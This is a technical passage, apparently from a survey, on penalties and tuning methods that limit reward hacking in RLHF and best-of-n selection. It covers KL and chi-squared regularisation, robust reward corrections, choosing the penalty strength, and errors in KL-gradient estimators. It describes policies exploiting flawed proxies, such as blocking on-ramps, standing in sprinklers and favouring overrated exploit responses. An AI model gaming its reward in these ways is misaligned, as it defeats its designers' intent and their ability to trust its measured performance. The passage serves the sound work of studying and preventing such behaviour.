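With a KL penalty, the covariance between true and proxy reward changes as the policy moves. With a chi-squared penalty, the original covariance determines the change in true reward until the probability of some response reaches zero, which happens at β = 0.203 in the example. For language models it would happen sooner, because the reference occasionally produces responses that score far below its average.

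### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and uses the same inequality to connect this definition to the penalty. The definition allows a proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy was too strict to be useful, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward could satisfy it.

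Let ρ be the correlation, and let σ_r and σ_r̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards, all under the base policy. The theorem is

(true gain)/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy gain)/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the standardised proxy that the true reward does not explain, which has variance 1 − ρ². This is a reason to subtract σ_r̂ · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from the proxy reward, which makes the penalty stronger when the correlation ρ is weaker. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.87 and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 1.09 for the best chi-squared policy.

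The paper constructs cases in which no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards. In one of them, most of the proxy's variation comes from differences between situations that the policy cannot choose, so the improvement the policy can make is small compared with σ_r̂, and the penalty outweighs it.

### Penalising actions or visited states

In a task with many steps, a policy can stay close to the reference policy at each step and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less each time. Each dose is close to what the reference policy would give, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

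The alternative is to penalise differences in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The paper proves that no penalty on average action divergence can guarantee an improvement, for any f-divergence and any scaling. In the counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one, with no way back, and a second policy doubles that chance. If the chance is small enough, the average divergence per step is negligible, yet the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds. The total KL over the run does not become negligible, which supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to track the total.

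The experiments cover five tasks. Besides the insulin simulator and the traffic simulator in which vehicles learn to block on-ramps, they include:

- a pandemic simulator, in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost;
- RLHF, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy;
- a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

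The next table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with each method at its best penalty coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
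| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, penalising visited states made far more difference than changing the divergence. Policies trained with penalties on actions did no better than the base policy, while those trained with penalties on states and actions achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. Chi-squared clearly beat KL only in the tomato task. In RLHF its lead was 0.13, smaller than the spread of 0.27 across the KL runs, although its own results varied less. The table makes every method look better than it would in practice, because it uses the coefficient with the best true reward, which a designer could not observe.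 However, chi-squared and state-based penalties performed well over a wider range of coefficients.

State-based penalties are harder to implement because occupancy measures have no convenient formula. The researchers trained a separate network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, then used its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures, so the penalty's accuracy depends on that network.

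For single-turn responses, the two kinds of penalty coincide. The prompt comes from a fixed distribution whatever the policy does, so its probability cancels:

[P(x) · π(y|x)] / [P(x) · π_ref(y|x)] = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

This equivalence holds for every f-divergence if the whole response counts as one action. It still holds for KL if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

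Chi-squared divergence does not add up over tokens in this way. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, their log ratios add up to 9.5, but the ratio for the whole response is about 13,800. A few long responses can therefore dominate a sampled estimate of chi-squared. Adding up a separate chi-squared penalty for each token gives a different objective. The equivalence between actions and states also fails when users or software tools reply unpredictably between the model's turns, because the policy then influences which situations it encounters. According to the paper, the choice should matter for such agents.

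### Guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons

Huang and colleagues study the case where a developer has a set of comparisons and cannot collect more. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving the tilted policy for the score gives r̂ = β ln w plus a constant for each prompt. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β ln w and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

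The χPO method replaces ln w with w + ln w, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL together. The KL part is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can set many responses' probabilities to zero, and their scores then can't be recovered from w. The chi-squared part ensures that w grows at most in proportion to 1/β.

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π* the designer might have wanted. With n comparisons, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order √(C/n), where

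C = E_π*[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + χ²(π*, π_ref).

C measures coverage. A policy that uses only the top tenth of the reference's responses has C = 10, so matching it takes about ten times as much data as matching the reference itself. Here the data's coverage of π* matters, whereas guarantees for methods such as DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if nobody wants that policy. Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which DPO's error shrinks only like 1/ln n, even with the best β, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. At these rates, going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves DPO's error and divides χPO's by about 32.

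The constants make the bound useless as a numerical forecast. One is exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, and it is about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β also depends on C, and according to the paper, it is unclear how to choose β from data.

A preliminary experiment trained models to summarise Reddit posts.

The table gives each method's win rate, with its standard error, for two values of β and for one or four passes over the data.

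| Method | β = 0.05, one pass | β = 0.05, four passes | β = 0.005, one pass | β = 0.005, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 38.0% ± 0.7 | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |
| χPO | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 51.6% ± 0.8 |

At the standard settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO are indistinguishable. χPO does far better when β is too low or training goes on too long. Part of that advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because χPO adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL penalty at the same β. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but not that it produces a better policy when both methods are well tuned.

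### Correcting the score instead

All these penalties use distance from the reference as a stand-in for uncertainty about the score. Distance can mislead, because the reward model may score some distant responses accurately and some nearby ones inaccurately. Several groups therefore argue for changing the score instead of penalising distance.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to identify where the reward model is reliable. Their reward model keeps its ability to predict text and learns which tokens are likely to come next in the reward-training data. During reinforcement learning, their method gives the lowest possible value to tokens that those data do not support and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. Dai and colleagues say this adds negligible computation.

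They tested the idea on responses from their RLHF runs, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where chance is 50%. With proxies of three sizes, their method reached a higher gold reward than standard PPO, a KL penalty, reward-model ensembles or a cap on the proxy reward. Its gold reward also kept rising at KL divergences where the gold reward of runs with a KL penalty had begun to fall.

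The method addresses errors only on unfamiliar text. If the exploit in the three-response example never appeared in the reward data, the method could exclude it and the policy could safely converge on the good response. If labellers had seen the exploit and overrated it, the method would leave its score unchanged. The definition of support also requires a probability above zero. A softmax gives every token such a probability, so any implementation needs a cut-off.

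Uncertainty about the score can instead enter as a deduction. Hahami and colleagues' cautious effective reward, in which an imagined adversary shifts the reward distribution downwards, equals

−β ln E[exp(−r̂/β)],

where the average runs over the plausible scores for one response. Their paper of June 2026 shows that it includes three existing ways of combining an ensemble of reward models. It approaches the ensemble's mean when β is large and its lowest score when β is near zero. For normally distributed scores it is the mean minus σ²/(2β), a variance penalty whose weight developers previously had to tune.

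In the three-response example, the policy's true reward depends on the size of that deduction. Without the deduction, the true reward is −3.51 at β = 0.5. If the designer assigns the exploit's score a standard deviation of 2 and treats the other scores as certain, the exploit's effective reward falls from 5 to 1 and the policy's true reward rises to 1.71. With a standard deviation of 1, the policy still chooses the exploit 32% of the time and its true reward is −0.44.

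The normal formula can also be too harsh. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two at −1. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, while the normal one gives −6.6, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution cannot be estimated well from a small sample. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Their argument is theoretical. This kind of penalty requires several reward models, or one whose final layer produces an uncertainty estimate, and the estimate must be calibrated well enough to track real errors.

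Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this kind of caution excessive. Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward, which can mean spreading probability over mediocre responses. They minimise the worst-case regret, the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same plausible reward. A reward counts as plausible if its average scores for a prompt's responses differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total. (The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must move to become another.)

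For a given policy, the worst case raises the score of a single response, the one with the highest r̂(y) − δπ(y). The best policy then gives every response except the top-scoring one a probability of (r̂(y) − t)/δ if its score exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. In training, the method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely produces, which requires only a small change to GRPO. The value of δ grows with the policy's KL from the reference.

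The exact solution does not depend on the reference's probabilities. In the three-response example, the exploit has the highest score, so the solution always gives it at least a third of the probability, and the true reward never exceeds −1. In real training the reference matters because the policy starts from it, and any protection against rare exploits depends on that starting point and on how far training goes. Wang and colleagues prove that their policy gets at least as much true reward as the standard robust one when the proxy ranks every response correctly, but in that case always choosing the top-scoring response would get the most.

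They compared nine methods of training a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using five seeds per method and a held-out reward model as the gold standard. The table shows seven of the methods at the point where the gold reward peaked. Rewards are improvements over the initial policy.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, δ growing with KL | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
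| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Behaviour-supported | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Standard robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The behaviour-supported method performed best in Dai and colleagues' experiments but worse than plain PPO in Wang and colleagues'. The two studies used different policies, proxies and data, and each group implemented the competing methods itself, so neither result is conclusive. Wang and colleagues included no runs with an explicit KL penalty, so their results do not show whether robust regret would beat one that was well tuned.

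The method needs the gold model to set the initial δ before training and to tune the other settings. In this experiment the gold model and the proxy were both versions of DeBERTa, an older language model, so the gold model may have missed errors that the two share.

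## Setting the penalty strength

Once a developer has chosen a proxy, a reference and a divergence, β determines how far the policy moves from the reference. True reward is often highest at an intermediate β, because a large β leaves real improvements unused and a small one favours responses that the proxy overrates. For the tilted policy, true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy falls to zero, measured over the policy's own responses. Finding that point requires trusted labels, so the search is easier if the curve of true reward against β has at most one turning point.

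### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem to this effect. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference's responses, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. Each policy then has a density p_θ(u), where the strength θ may be λ or the n of best-of-n. The theorem assumes that

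- the ratio of a stronger policy's density to a weaker one's increases with u;
- the rate at which ln p_θ(u) changes with θ also increases with u;
- the true reward is bounded and non-negative.

Tilting and best-of-n both meet the first two conditions. Under the theorem, expected true reward follows one of four patterns as θ increases: it only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

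| Case | Effect of weak optimisation on true reward | Effect of strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Raises it | Raises it |
| Reward hacking | Raises it | Lowers it |
| "Reward grokking" | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Immediate decline | Lowers it | Lowers it |

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Under tilting, the expected true reward is 0.09 at λ = 0, 0.72 at λ = 25, 0.31 at λ = 300 and 0.99 at λ = 5,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with θ.

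The conclusion does hold for tilting and best-of-n if we make the stronger assumption that average true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile increases. Even then, it holds only for each prompt separately, because curves that peak at different strengths on different prompts can add up to a curve with several peaks. A developer should therefore look at the whole curve, since a search that stops at the first decline may miss a higher peak.

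Even a very crude proxy can help if the optimisation is weak enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which fully maximising a proxy leads to disaster unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences. They then add a KL penalty, using a reference that picks at random among the best policies open to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the preferences. For any limit above zero on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ do better on average than this reference. This mainly requires that the policies in the reference sometimes differ in true value.

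This is unsurprising given the covariance identity, because a proxy can have a positive covariance with the true reward while containing little information about it. But the theorem gives no method for finding the proxy or the λ, and the gain may be tiny.

### Fixed coefficients and controllers

The simplest procedure is to train a policy at each of several values of β and label a sample of each policy's responses. This takes one training run per value, and the chosen β does not carry over to a reward model with a different scale. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acted much like early stopping, so labelling responses from several checkpoints of a single run may be a useful first step that requires less training.

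A controller adjusts β during training to hold the KL near a target. It measures the KL on each batch, raises β slightly if the KL is above the target and lowers it slightly if the KL is below. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used such a controller in 2019. If training converges, the result is the tilted policy at the target KL. The scale of the scores doesn't affect this result, because the controller doubles β if every score is doubled.

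Training starts with a KL of zero, however, so the controller begins by lowering β. If it can change β by 2% per update, β falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 updates with the KL below the target, and the policy may then overshoot the target. A lower limit on β guards against this.

The developer still has to choose the target. In the three-response example, a target of 0.33 nats gives almost the best possible true reward, 0.49, but a target of 2.61 nats gives −1.08. In the experiment where Pythia learned to repeat the word "the", the software steered the KL towards a fixed target throughout.

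### Sweeping the strength offline

A developer can compare many strengths without training a policy by reweighting responses from the reference, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* did.

1. Draw N responses to each prompt and score them with the proxy.
2. For each λ, give response i the weight W_i = exp(λ r̂_i) / Σ exp(λ r̂_j), so that the weights sum to 1.
3. Use the weights to average the proxy scores and the trusted labels, and estimate the KL as Σ W_i ln(N W_i).
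4. Compute the effective sample size, 1 / Σ W_i², which shows how many equally weighted responses would be about as informative.

With N = 8,192, a pool for the three-response example should contain about 8 exploits, with an 89% chance of between 4 and 12. The next table shows how the estimate of true reward depends on the number of exploits.

| λ | β | Estimate with 4 exploits | With 8 | With 12 | Effective sample size with 8 |
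|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 6,430 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 2,740 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 930 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.12 | −1.04 | −1.67 | 55 |

The estimated peak is at λ ≈ 1.0 with 4 exploits and at λ ≈ 0.7 with 12. The estimate at λ = 1 depends on a handful of responses, despite a seemingly adequate effective sample size of 930. The developer should therefore check how much of the total weight the few highest-scoring responses hold.

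With N responses per prompt, the effective sample size is at most N · exp(−KL). Keeping it at 100 therefore takes at least 740 responses per prompt at 2 nats, 15,000 at 5 nats and 2.2 million at 10 nats. A pool of 8,192 responses can represent a KL of at most about 9 nats. Reinforcement learning often exceeds that, and the sweep then gives no information about where the policy ends up.

Labelling every response in the pool is usually too expensive, and labelling a random subset wastes most of the effort. In the example, 100 randomly chosen responses have a 90% chance of including no exploit, in which case the developer would conclude from the sweep that no penalty is best. Sampling responses with probability proportional to exp(λ r̂), using the largest λ under consideration, works better. At λ = 1, about 8 of 100 labelled responses are then exploits, and the chance of missing them all is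 about 1 in 6,000. The developer can then estimate results at a smaller strength λ' by weighting each labelled response by exp((λ' − λ) r̂).

### Setting the strength when the model answers

Some methods skip training and apply the chosen penalty strength each time the model answers. Soft best-of-n draws n responses from the reference, scores them and selects response i with probability proportional to exp(λ r̂_i). At λ = 0 the method samples from the reference, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed while n grows, it approaches the tilted policy.

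Both settings limit the optimisation. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL from the reference is at most

ln[n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−λ))].

For n = 75, the bound is 0.98 nats at λ = 1 and 3.91 at λ = 5, and it approaches ln 75, or 4.32, as λ grows. (For ordinary best-of-n, the usual formula gives a tighter bound.)

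The two limits are not interchangeable. The table gives the expected true reward of ordinary best-of-n in the three-response example.

| n | P(exploit) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 1.52 |
| 33 | 0.032 | 1.71 |
| 256 | 0.226 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | −2.43 |

Best-of-n with n = 33 achieves more than three times the true reward that the tilted policy reaches at any β. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the exploit's 3-point lead over the good response helps it no more than a lead of 0.01 would. At n = 1,000, softening the choice to λ ≈ 0.8 raises true reward from −2.43 to about 0.50, still far below what a smaller n achieves. When the main danger is a rare response with a hugely inflated score, limiting n works better than softening the choice.

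Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, replaces the fixed n with a random one. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples that many responses plus one, and keeps the highest-scoring. The chance that all of them fall below percentile u is u · exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating gives the density of the chosen percentile:

(1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

The factor exp(μu) resembles a tilt, and Khalaf and colleagues calculate that Best-of-Poisson's KL exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same average percentile by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n is within about 0.02 nats by the same measure, so the main practical gain is that μ can vary continuously, while n must be a whole number. The close match also holds only when scores are converted to percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson as a stand-in for RLHF, but RLHF normally uses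 raw scores, which give much more weight to a large lead.

HedgeTune is their algorithm for choosing the strength. It takes a calibration set of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the strength at which the slope of expected true reward is zero. For best-of-n, the equation is

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

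where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. In their toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), with a maximum of 1. The solution is n = √(12 · 13), or about 12.5. True reward rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and falls back to 0.19 by n = 156. If the curve turns more than once, the equation has several solutions, and one of them is a minimum. Khalaf and colleagues also note that their guarantee of a turning point does not cover soft best-of-n.

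In a test on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, the proxy matched the true reward except among the top-ranked summaries, whose order it reversed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from n ≈ 50 onwards.

A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, a gold reward model trained on human preferences, and small proxy models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. In runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and stayed nearly flat as n increased. In some runs, optimising the proxy lowered true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to optimise at all. In others, true reward fell or stagnated at first and rose only at large n, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the improvement.

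### Tempering the reference

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adds a second setting, an exponent α on the reference, which makes the policy proportional to

π_ref(y)^α · exp(λ r̂(y)).

The usual tilted policy has α = 1. A larger α sharpens the reference, making rare responses rarer, and α = 0 removes the reference's influence. The method chooses α and λ (β in the paper) together by gradient ascent on the average true reward of a labelled calibration set.

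One experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images and a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 63.4% correctly when sampled, or 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The researchers built an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could control, then calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. Combining the model and the proxy generally worked better than using either alone. Calibration put α close to zero when the proxy was accurate and relied more on the model when the proxy was mediocre. With α fixed at 1 and λ not allowed to be negative, which is essentially HedgeTune, λ dropped to zero once the proxy's accuracy fell to 40%. A negative λ did better there, because such a proxy is a fairly reliable guide to which answers are wrong.

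In the three-response example, α = 2 raises the best true reward from 0.49 to 0.78, because squaring the probabilities makes the exploit rarer relative to the other responses. But the exponent acts on each wording separately. Suppose the good answer has 99 equally likely wordings, while the ordinary answer and the exploit have one each. Each good wording then has the same reference probability as the exploit, so squaring leaves the ratio between them unchanged and makes both far rarer relative to the ordinary answer. The best true reward falls to almost zero. The science questions had at most five answers, so the experiment could not reveal this problem.

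### Different errors need different settings

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the control model proposed 75 short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator predicted their results and scored them for safety and progress. The researchers introduced one of three errors into this simulator: it misplaced objects by around 10 centimetres in each direction, made the arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly.

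The table compares always choosing the top-scoring sequence with a softened choice. "Safe" is the share of episodes that finished the task without breaking a safety rule, and "violation" is the share that broke one.

| Error in the simulator | Top-scoring choice | Softened choice | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% safe, 7.8% violation | 53.0% safe, 5.2% violation | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% safe, 9.5% violation | 52.2% safe, 7.2% violation | 8 |
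| Objects misplaced | 44.5% safe, 9.8% violation | 45.8% safe, 8.2% violation | 2 |

Without any selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. Khattar and colleagues report that no single λ was best on both measures for every error. They divide scores by their typical spread before multiplying by λ, so at λ = 16 a lead of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 9 million. Softening at that level affects the choice only when scores are nearly tied.

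The evidence for each gain is modest. With 600 episodes per setting, the standard error of a difference in safe completion is about 2.9 points if episodes are independent. The researchers also compared the values of λ on the same episodes that the table reports.

Calibrating the weights on the safety and progress scores with the method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* did not solve the problem either. For each of the two arm errors, the weights were fitted on three tasks and tested on 57 others. Safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly. For misplaced objects, the fitted safety weight was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

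More candidates also produced more unsafe choices that the simulator had predicted to be safe. With misplaced objects, these rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, even under a rule that rejected every action with a predicted violation. The rule could not catch these errors because it relied on the same faulty predictions.

### One coefficient, many prompts

The same β gives different KLs on different prompts, because the KL depends on how widely the scores vary. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the KL is σ²/(2β²). At β = 1, that is 0.125 nats for a prompt with σ = 0.5 and 4.5 nats for one with σ = 3.

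An average over prompts can therefore hide exploitation. Suppose one prompt in ten has the responses from the three-response example. The other nine have no exploit. Each has an ordinary response with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and the proxy scores them correctly at 0 and 2.

| β | Average KL | KL on flawed prompts | Average true reward | True reward on flawed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
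| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 5.19 | 1.19 | −3.51 |
| Near 0 | 2.76 | 6.91 | 1.30 | −5.00 |

Average true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would remove the penalty. The policy would then end up giving the exploit every time on one prompt in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the exploit does. A developer who cares about the worst cases should plot the distribution of KL over prompts and label extra responses to the prompts where it is highest.

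Aminian and colleagues assume that developers convert scores to percentiles separately for each prompt, in which case λ = 10 always gives a KL of about 1.3 nats. The drawback of holding the KL constant across prompts is that training pushes the policy as hard on a prompt where all the responses are almost equally good, and score differences are mostly noise, as on one where the choice of response matters.

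### Signs of a poor setting

| Sign | What it suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled reward falls while proxy reward rises | Penalty too weak | Losses smaller than the sampling error; errors that the labels share |
| Among the policy's responses to one prompt, labels and proxy no longer correlate | Near or past a peak | Exploits too rare to appear in the sample |
| A few prompts have much higher KL than the rest | Penalty too weak on those prompts | Exploits that need little KL; real improvements can also raise KL |
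| Responses become more alike or change sharply in length | Penalty possibly too weak | Exploits that vary in wording and length |
| Labelled reward is still rising at the weakest penalty tried | Penalty possibly too strong | Exploits that appear only under stronger optimisation; losses on a minority of prompts |
| Scores and KL stay close to the reference's | Penalty too strong | The scores may hardly vary, or training may have failed |

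A decline in true reward can easily go undetected with a small set of labels. If true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difference between two policies with 200 independent labels each has a standard error of 0.1, so a real loss of 0.1 would usually go unnoticed. If 1% of responses are exploits, there is a 13% chance that 200 labelled responses include none.

More labels do not help if they contain the same error as the proxy. Suppose the trusted judge in the three-response example gives the exploit a score of 3 instead of −5. The judge then ranks the responses in the same order as the proxy, so the labelled reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, and every check based on it favours a weaker penalty. Labels from a different source, such as specialists who check facts or tests that run the code, are more likely to reveal the error than more labels from the same judge.

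## Verifying that training applied the intended penalty

A well-chosen β has its intended effect only if training comes close to the tilted policy, but the network may be unable to represent that policy. Training also estimates each update from a limited sample of responses, and developers usually stop before it converges. PPO's clipping also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, between rounds of sampling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the penalised objective.

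The code may apply a different penalty from the one in the equation. This is easy to miss because the KL divergence on the training dashboard can be correct while the updates reduce a different quantity.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

Training software estimates the KL divergence from the tokens it samples. Let w again be the policy's probability divided by the reference's, now for a single token given the text before it. The common estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

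- k1 = ln w
- k2 = ½ (ln w)²
- k3 = 1/w − 1 + ln w

Averaged over the policy's samples, k1 gives the KL divergence by definition, and k3 gives it because 1/w averages 1 under the policy. k3 is also never negative. The average of k2 is close to the KL divergence only when the two distributions are similar. The table applies all three to the two-response example, where the reference gives each response a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives A a probability of 0.9.

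| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Many developers prefer k3 because it is usually less noisy than k1. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.55, the standard deviation of k3 is about 150 times smaller than that of k1. At 0.9, k3 is no longer less noisy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the variance of k3 can be infinite when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails.

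Other changes to the estimate can bias it. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that AlpacaFarm, an open RLHF framework, replaces negative values of k1 with zero. This reduces the noise, but in the example it raises the average from 0.37 to 0.53. A safer way to reduce noise is to average over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) found that such an estimator made RLHF training more reliable.

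### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, not its value. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k · ∇ ln π].

InstructGPT's code subtracted the estimate from the reward, which supplies only the second part. GRPO's code adds the estimate to the loss, which the software differentiates and minimises. This supplies only the first part, because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed. Whether one part is enough depends on the estimator. The table treats a whole response as a single choice and lists the factor by which each method multiplies ∇ ln π.

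| Estimator and placement | Factor | What training penalises |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ln w | KL(π, π_ref) |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Nothing |
| k2 in the loss | ln w | KL(π, π_ref) |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − 1/w | KL(π_ref, π) |
| k3 in the reward | 1/w − 1 + ln w | KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π_ref, π) |

With k1 in the loss, the gradient ∇ ln π averages to zero over the policy's samples because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the term adds noise but no penalty. With k3 in the loss, averaging −(1/w) · ∇ ln π over the policy's samples gives −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇ ln π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), even though k3 is an unbiased estimate of KL(π, π_ref).

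Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, identified this problem in several open-source projects. Liu and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty, which is also true, because 1 − 1/w is close to ln w when w is near 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same results for the three estimators as losses. (The names invite confusion. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref, π) the reverse KL, while most of the other papers use that name for KL(π, π_ref).)

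The two factors diverge as the policy moves away from the reference. For a response that the policy has made 1,000 times as likely, the correct factor is 6.9, but k3 in the loss gives just under 1. For a response made 100 times rarer, the correct factor is −4.6, but k3 gives −99. Training with k3 in the loss therefore penalises rare exploits too weakly, as KL(π_ref, π) does. In the three-response example at β = 2, the tilted policy chooses the exploit 1% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.40, while the optimum under KL(π_ref, π) at the same β chooses it 57% of the time and earns −2.7.

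Placing k3 in the reward is worse still. The objective then rewards a large KL(π_ref, π), which grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference gives approaches zero. The objective is therefore unbounded for every β.

In a language model, an early token affects which tokens can follow, and therefore the later KL terms. Tang and Munos explain that adding up separate losses for each token omits this effect. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as one action, so it does not apply to k2 computed token by token. The full gradient weights each token's ∇ ln π by the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards.

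All these results also assume that the current policy generated the responses. If an older version did, the code has to reweight them. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what weighting each variant needs.

### How much the error matters in practice

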